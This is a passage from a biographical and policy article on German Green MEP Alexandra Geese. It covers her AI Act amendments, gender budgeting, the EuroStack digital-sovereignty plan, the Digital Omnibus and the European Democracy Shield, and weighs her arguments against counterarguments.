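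The Act also gave civil society less than she wanted. Amendment 1671 would have required anyone using a high-risk system to publish an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights before each new use, and to consult affected groups and civil society. Users who found no adequate way to reduce the risks could not have used the system. The Act requires an assessment only from certain users, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, and does not oblige them to consult anyone. Amendment 774 would have required the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses at least every six months, while the Act provides for a yearly review.

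Her objection about risks to society had more success, though not in the way she proposed. Amendment 607 called for certain AI systems in social media to be classed as high-risk because they can spread disinformation and deepen polarisation. The Act's final list of high-risk systems does not include recommender systems, although the DSA's risk assessments cover those of the largest platforms. But the Act contains rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the 2021 draft had no such rules. In the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, co-rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache said the rules ensure that these models do not present systemic risks to the Union.

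Greens/EFA also counted as successes the bans on monitoring the emotions of students and employees and on some forms of predictive policing. Geese had signed amendments proposing broader versions of both bans. In *AI Act deal*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp credited Parliament with key safeguards but said the member states had left people without protection where they would need it most.

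One of her amendments fits poorly with her concern about discrimination. To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority, its developer usually needs data on people's ethnic origin, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly. The Commission wanted to allow this use with safeguards. Amendment 1735 deleted the permission, protecting privacy but making bias harder to detect. Amendment 628, however, kept a sentence in the preamble saying that developers should have the permission.

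Neither these amendments nor the eco interview discuss the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI.

### Gender equality in the EU budget

In the Committee on Budgets (BUDG), Geese was co-rapporteur for the Technical Support Instrument, a programme that pays for experts to help national governments plan and carry out reforms. It has a budget of €864 million for 2021 to 2027, and governments have to apply for the help. Geese had a more senior role in this law than in the DSA, which was a larger law.

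Geese was also the committee's standing rapporteur for gender equality and argued there for gender budgeting. In her application for a second term, she used transport as an example, calling for more spending on public transport and cycle paths than on roads.

For example, suppose a city spends €15 million on roads and €5 million on buses, and men account for 60 percent of car use and women for 60 percent of bus use. Divided by use, €11 million of this spending benefits men and €9 million benefits women. If the city moves €5 million from roads to buses, each group gets €10 million. This method reveals an unintended effect, but it cannot determine the right budget, because buses use roads too and a city also has to consider safety, emissions and repair costs.

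Geese reported in 2023 that EU funding for citizens' exchanges, women's organisations and the prevention of violence had almost doubled, and that negotiations she had initiated to triple the money for women's shelters were under way. She gave no amounts in euros, so the absolute size of the increases is unclear. The increases are also mostly in targeted spending, whereas gender budgeting is supposed to examine the whole budget.

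Geese also mentioned that, following a Green initiative, the Commission has to calculate how all EU spending affects gender equality. She wanted to use the figures in the negotiations on the next long-term budget to distribute EU funds more fairly.

### Vice-chair of the group

Geese was a vice-chair of Greens/EFA from 10 November 2022 to 15 July 2024, the day before the newly elected Parliament first met. The vice-chairs help the two co-chairs lead the group. She described her task as helping to position the group strategically so that it could make every area of European policy greener.

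Her main proposal to that end was a Digital Sustainability Act, which would set environmental standards for software, connected devices and AI, and require data centres to be climate-neutral. The AI Act amendments under her name already included a requirement to design high-risk systems so that they can measure their own energy use. A German Green party conference backed her motion for the new law by a large majority in 2022, and the party included the idea in its programme for the 2024 European election.

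## Re-election in 2024 and work on digital sovereignty

Geese was no longer an outsider when she applied for a second term at the Greens' conference in Karlsruhe in November 2023. Her application listed four endorsements, up from two in 2018. They came from the state party in North Rhine-Westphalia and three federal working groups, on digital affairs and media, democracy and law, and women's policy. She had also taken part in the party's coalition negotiations at federal level and in her home state.

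The application was now mainly about democracy. She again argued that ranking posts by engagement helps far-right parties, which she said use lies and hatred online to make people afraid of migration, women's and queer rights and climate policy. She wanted to build on the Digital Services Act (DSA) so that platforms would promote democracy again, as she thought they had with MeToo and Black Lives Matter. These examples fit awkwardly with her argument, because both movements spread on platforms that already ranked posts by engagement. She also repeated her call for a Digital Sustainability Act and suggested alliances with trade unions, churches and campaign groups to help Green politics succeed despite disinformation.

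Die Bundeswahlleiterin's *Die Wahlbewerberinnen und Wahlbewerber aus der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2024), the official register of candidates, shows that the Greens again ran a single national list of 40 names, 22 women and 18 men. On 9 June 2024 the party's share of the vote fell from 20.5 to 11.9 percent, and it won 12 seats instead of 21. Geese kept her seat, but she would have lost it if she had been 17th on the list, as she was in 2019.

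Geese's committees changed with the new term. As of March 2026, the European Parliament's page on her lists her as a full member of the industry committee (ITRE) and the women's rights committee (FEMM), a substitute on the internal market committee (IMCO) and a member of the delegation for relations with the United States. ITRE deals with industrial policy, research funding and telecoms, so she has moved from the committee that regulates platforms to one more concerned with who builds the technology. According to her CV, she has also been a member of the Special Committee on the European Democracy Shield (EUDS) since February 2025 and coordinates the Greens' work there.

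Her profiles on the websites of the Green European Journal and the Heinrich Böll Foundation's Greek office are out of date. They still list her as a member of the budget committee and a full member of IMCO, posts she held only in her first term.

### EuroStack

Since her re-election, Geese has worked mainly on digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to run and regulate its digital infrastructure without depending on foreign companies or governments. The plan most closely associated with her is EuroStack, a proposal to build European alternatives in as many layers of the digital "stack" as possible. A stack is the set of technologies behind a digital service, arranged in layers that each rely on the ones below.

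*EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025), a report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, sets out the most detailed version. It distinguishes seven layers, listed here from the bottom up.

| Layer | What it contains | Proposed European component |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Rare earths and other materials, energy, skilled labour | None named |
| Chips | Processors, memory, graphics chips | EuroChips |
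| Networks | Mobile phone masts, fibre-optic lines, undersea cables | EuroConnect |
| Connected devices | Phones, laptops, sensors | SmartEurope IoT |
| Cloud | Data storage and computing power | SovereignCloud |
| Software | Operating systems, applications, security | EuroOS, with a digital identity wallet and the digital euro |
| Data and AI | Shared data, AI models | DataCommons and SovereignAI |

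Europe is weak in most of these. According to Bria and colleagues, it imports more than 80 percent of its digital technology. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths. Europe uses about 20 percent of the world's microchips and makes 9 percent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have almost 70 percent of the European market for cloud infrastructure, while the largest European provider has 2 percent. About 70 percent of the foundational AI models developed since 2017 come from the United States.

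The plan covers the whole technology stack because dependence in one layer can undo independence in another. If a town hall replaces its American office software with a European product but runs it on an American cloud, the American government may still be able to demand the data. If it moves to a European cloud as well, the servers probably still contain American-designed chips. Covering every layer is expensive, and Bria and colleagues propose investing €300 billion over ten years. The first €10 billion of a new European Sovereign Tech Fund would pay for working prototypes, chosen in an open competition.

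An interviewer for the Heinrich Böll Foundation and a speaker profile from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, both call Geese a co-founder of EuroStack. This is fair for the movement as a whole, which EuroStack's *Who We Are* traces to a conference in the European Parliament on 24 September 2024. Geese organised it with the competition economist Cristina Caffarra; Francesca Bria; Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal; and Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the Christian Democrat MEP Axel Voss. MEPs from the centre-right, the Social Democrats, the liberals and the Greens backed the invitation, AlgoSoc's *Toward European Digital Independence* (2024), which emphasised public infrastructure such as open AI models, digital identity and payments.

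Geese did not coin the name, which Bria had used in a blog post in December 2023. She did not write the main texts either, but she was one of the reviewers of Bria's report, along with Voss and the Social Democrat Matthias Ecke. The companies' first pitch paper, *#EuroStack* (Berjon, Caffarra and colleagues, 2025), lists Zenner as a contributor but not Geese.

After the conference the organisers pursued the idea in different ways. Bria worked with foundations and think tanks on a plan for public policy. Caffarra gathered technology companies into a group that insists industry has to lead, rather than academics, civil society or officials. In October 2025 the companies set up a non-profit foundation with Caffarra as acting chair. The foundation's board includes people from Proton, Nextcloud, Ecosia and other European firms, and it expects private capital to provide most of the money, according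 to EuroStack's *A foundation to BUILD*.

The companies had already asked the Commission in EuroStack's *Open Letter* (2025) to formally require public bodies to "Buy European", offer incentives to private buyers and create a fund for the most expensive technologies. The letter had almost 90 signatories in March 2025, including Airbus, according to heise online's *Industry calls on EU Commission to launch "Buy European" initiative*. EuroStack says the number has since risen to nearly 500.

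Geese agrees with the companies about public procurement, but her reasons are closer to Bria's. The companies' foundation complains that discussions about "our values" do not create economic incentives. Geese told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that Europe should build on strengths rooted in its values. She wants democratic control over infrastructure as well as more European suppliers.

### Her case for procurement, open source and specialised AI

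In the same 2026 interview, Geese said that Europe needs an industrial policy as well as regulation and enforcement. She would begin by analysing Europe's strengths and weaknesses across all the layers, then invest where it already has an advantage or can close a strategic gap. Public bodies would buy the results, giving suppliers a reliable market. She also wants to promote open-source technology, whose code anyone can inspect, use and change. She thinks Europe should concentrate on specialised AI systems for industry, healthcare, transport and energy rather than try to catch up with American companies in generative AI.

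In *Why this was a good AND bad week for digital sovereignty*, Geese (2025) named three priorities. One was European social networks without surveillance or harmful algorithms. Another was new procurement rules that direct more public money to European companies, which she said would process data securely, build expertise in Europe and pay taxes there. The last was a law on cloud and AI to determine which clouds are secure and which sensitive data must be stored in them.

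The social networks offer another way to meet a demand her group had lost in the DSA negotiations, that users should be able to choose another provider's recommender system. In February 2026 Greens/EFA invited European technology firms to Parliament for its *EU Tech Stars Summit*. The programme lists Geese as moderator of a panel on algorithms that give users a choice. The speakers included people from Mastodon and from Flashes, an app for the Bluesky network. If such services attract enough users, people will get the choice without a new law. But most people stay on a network because their friends are there, and none of her three measures deals directly with that.

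#### Cost

Spending €300 billion over ten years would mean €30 billion a year, or around 15 percent of the EU's annual budget of just under €200 billion. Private investors and national governments would have to provide much of the money, which they could otherwise spend on defence, energy or housing. Geese named her priorities when asked what she would do with an unlimited budget, so she did not have to say what she would cut. "Buy European" would also cost local bodies such as hospitals and school authorities money. They would have to move their files, retrain their staff and perhaps accept a product with fewer functions.

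Supporters can answer that current prices don't reflect the risk of relying on a supplier that a foreign government could order to stop serving Europe. That is a good argument for paying more for a few critical systems, such as health records or power grid software, but a weaker one for ordinary office work, where an interruption would only be a nuisance.

The money could also be wasted. Bria and colleagues acknowledge that Gaia-X, an earlier European cloud project, suffered from competing national agendas, red tape and lack of a common vision. They propose a better governance structure, but the same governments would have to agree on it.

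#### Protectionism

Critics can object that a duty to buy European is protectionism that would shelter local firms from competition and invite retaliation from the United States. The companies reply in their letter that they want to give European suppliers room to compete, not to exclude foreign ones or "decouple" from American technology. Bria and colleagues also reject protectionism, but they want "Europe-first" purchasing as a matter of principle, with exceptions only after an objective assessment of the risks. For an American supplier, the effect would be almost the same as mild protectionism.

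A better defence is that some protection is justified because the market is already so concentrated that a new European cloud provider can hardly win enough customers to become competitive. This argument holds only if the preference ends once the European firms have grown, since otherwise they have little reason to improve. The companies calling for the rule would also sell more under it. The European Parliament's *Past meetings* shows that Geese has met some of the likely beneficiaries, including Nextcloud, T-Systems and Schwarz Digits. Such meetings are normal for an MEP on the industry committee, and she has declared them, but she cannot learn from them what the schools and hospitals would think.

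Someone must also decide what counts as European. Geese accused the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, of considering putting EU labels on American products, which she calls "sovereignty-washing". In their letter, the companies refer to "European-led and assembled" solutions and accept that their supply chains may be complex. Their foundation is working on a certificate, whose criteria will have to exclude relabelled American services but admit European ones that use American chips.

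#### Falling behind in frontier AI

Her advice on AI is the riskiest part of the programme. Specialised AI often consists of a general model that a company has adapted to a particular task. A European firm that sells software for summarising patients' records may therefore depend on an American model, which would give it the same problem as the town hall at a higher layer of the technology. Bria and colleagues want Europe to build and control its own core AI capabilities, partly because most foundational models come from the United States. If general models keep improving, their owners could also gain an advantage in the sectors Geese wants to concentrate on.

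The best reply is that Europe would probably lose a spending race and that a late copy of an American product would find few buyers. European manufacturers and hospitals have expertise and data that the American companies lack. Open models, which firms can download and run on their own computers, would also make Europe less dependent because nobody can switch them off remotely. But European firms would still rely on others to release newer models. Geese's plan could make good use of AI while leaving Europe dependent on others for the layer that may matter most, and she did not address this in the interview.

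### The technological sovereignty report

In 2025 ITRE wrote a non-binding own-initiative report on technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure. Geese was shadow rapporteur for Greens/EFA, which had proposed the report. The rapporteur was Sarah Knafo, a French MEP from the far-right party Reconquête.

Even isolated groups get some rapporteurships, but most other groups refuse to cooperate with the far right, a practice known as the *cordon sanitaire*. On this report, those groups negotiated a text among themselves and outvoted Knafo. When the committee adopted it on 3 June 2025, Geese called it a good common report. But in Greens/EFA's *Quote from MEP Alexandra Geese* (2025), she objected that Knafo had kept her name on it and was "selling the work of the democratic forces as her own". She called on the far right to withdraw the name.

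Knafo could point out that a rapporteur presents the committee's text, including the changes she voted against, and does not have to give up the post after a defeat. But people usually refer to a report by its rapporteur's name and assume that she wrote it, so Geese had reason to worry that Knafo would get the credit. Nationalists can also easily sound like the Greens when they talk about sovereignty.

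### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One part concerns the AI Act and the other mainly data protection and cookies. The Commission said it wanted to simplify the rules. Geese replied the same day that simplification must not become "a back door for deregulation" that benefits large technology companies.

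She argued that European technology firms suffer less from data protection than from a lack of investment and of certainty for long-term planning, so weaker rules would mainly help American and Chinese companies, which could extract European data more easily. This is a serious objection to a measure that the Commission presented as help for European business, but complicated rules do weigh more heavily on small firms, which have fewer customers over whom to spread legal costs. The companies in the EuroStack campaign, Geese's allies on procurement, wrote in their letter that Europe "cannot regulate itself out of its laggard position".

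On data, her main objection was to the use of personal information for training AI without people's consent. She incorrectly wrote in her newsletter that the Commission wanted to remove users' current option to object. The proposal would let companies rely on their own "legitimate interest" instead of consent, but it includes an unconditional right to object. She was more careful in her press release, where she mentioned safeguards but reasonably doubted that they would work in practice, since people can hardly object to a use they have never heard of.

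She also opposed a narrower definition of personal data. Under the proposal, if a company passed on the browsing history of a numbered user who had been reading about diabetes, and could not itself link the number to a name, the record might no longer count as personal data in the company's hands. Geese pointed out that advertisers do not need a name to target someone. In support of the change, the Commission could cite a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that such data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them, but the judgment does not remove her worry about targeting.

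Her criticisms of the AI part included:

- a 16-month delay to the rules for high-risk systems
- wider permission to use sensitive data to correct bias
- more testing of high-risk systems in real conditions
- exemptions for small and medium-sized companies, although the harm a system causes does not depend on the size of its maker.

The point about company size is right for safety, but less paperwork does not have to mean lower safety standards. On sensitive data, she faced the same conflict between protecting privacy and detecting bias as she had with her AI Act amendments.

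The case for the delay was that companies were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply, and that enforcing the rules without them would have created legal uncertainty. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), MEPs gave the AI part their final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Most of the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, the 16-month delay to which Geese had objected. Those for AI in regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028. The law also bans apps that produce fake nude images of people, a form of abuse close to the one she had tried to tackle in the DSA. Tying the ban to the delay made it harder to vote against the package, which may partly explain the many abstentions.

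The data part is still under negotiation. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. They left the definition of personal data largely unchanged but want new rules on pseudonymised data to make AI training easier. Companies could also train AI on personal data that isn't pseudonymised if they have a legitimate interest, and people would keep the right to object. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which the trilogue can begin.

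Geese had welcomed a Commission proposal to let people set their tracking preferences once in their browser instead of clicking through a banner on every website. The member states rejected it after Germany and France warned of damage to the European economy. The member states would instead allow more cookies without consent, which would mean fewer banners but in some cases more tracking.

### The European Democracy Shield and American pressure

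A week before the Omnibus, the Commission had published the European Democracy Shield, a plan to protect elections and public debate from foreign interference and disinformation. It includes a centre for sharing information between governments, a network of fact-checkers and support for independent media. In "A Shield Without a Sword", a December 2025 article for the Green European Journal, Geese argued that the plan recognises the systemic risk to Europe but does not address the root causes.

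In her view the main cause is the way large platforms rank content, and fact-checkers can do little about it because they usually check a false story after it has spread. The Commission can reply that the DSA already gives it powers over ranking and that it does not need a second law for the same purpose, but this defence depends on the Commission using those powers. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, Geese welcomed the political signal but wrote that the fine failed to protect democracy.

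Enforcement has also caused a dispute with the United States, whose government regards the DSA as censorship of American companies and their users. Four days after the fine, Geese described the new US National Security Strategy as an all-out attack on the EU and wrote that Washington was calling for its abolition. The strategy attacks the EU and welcomes the growing influence of "patriotic" European parties, but it does not call for the EU's abolition. Her claim that American control of the main platforms lets Washington influence European opinion is better supported.

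Later that December, the US government barred five Europeans from entering the country over what it called efforts to censor American speech. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA, and the two heads of HateAid, the German organisation that had backed Parliament's article on pornography sites. On 3 March 2026 Geese submitted a written question to the Commission about protecting EU officials and civil society from foreign sanctions and violations of privacy linked to the DSA. The DSA relies on outside organisations to report illegal content and study the platforms' risks, and some may do less of this if their staff could be barred from the United States.
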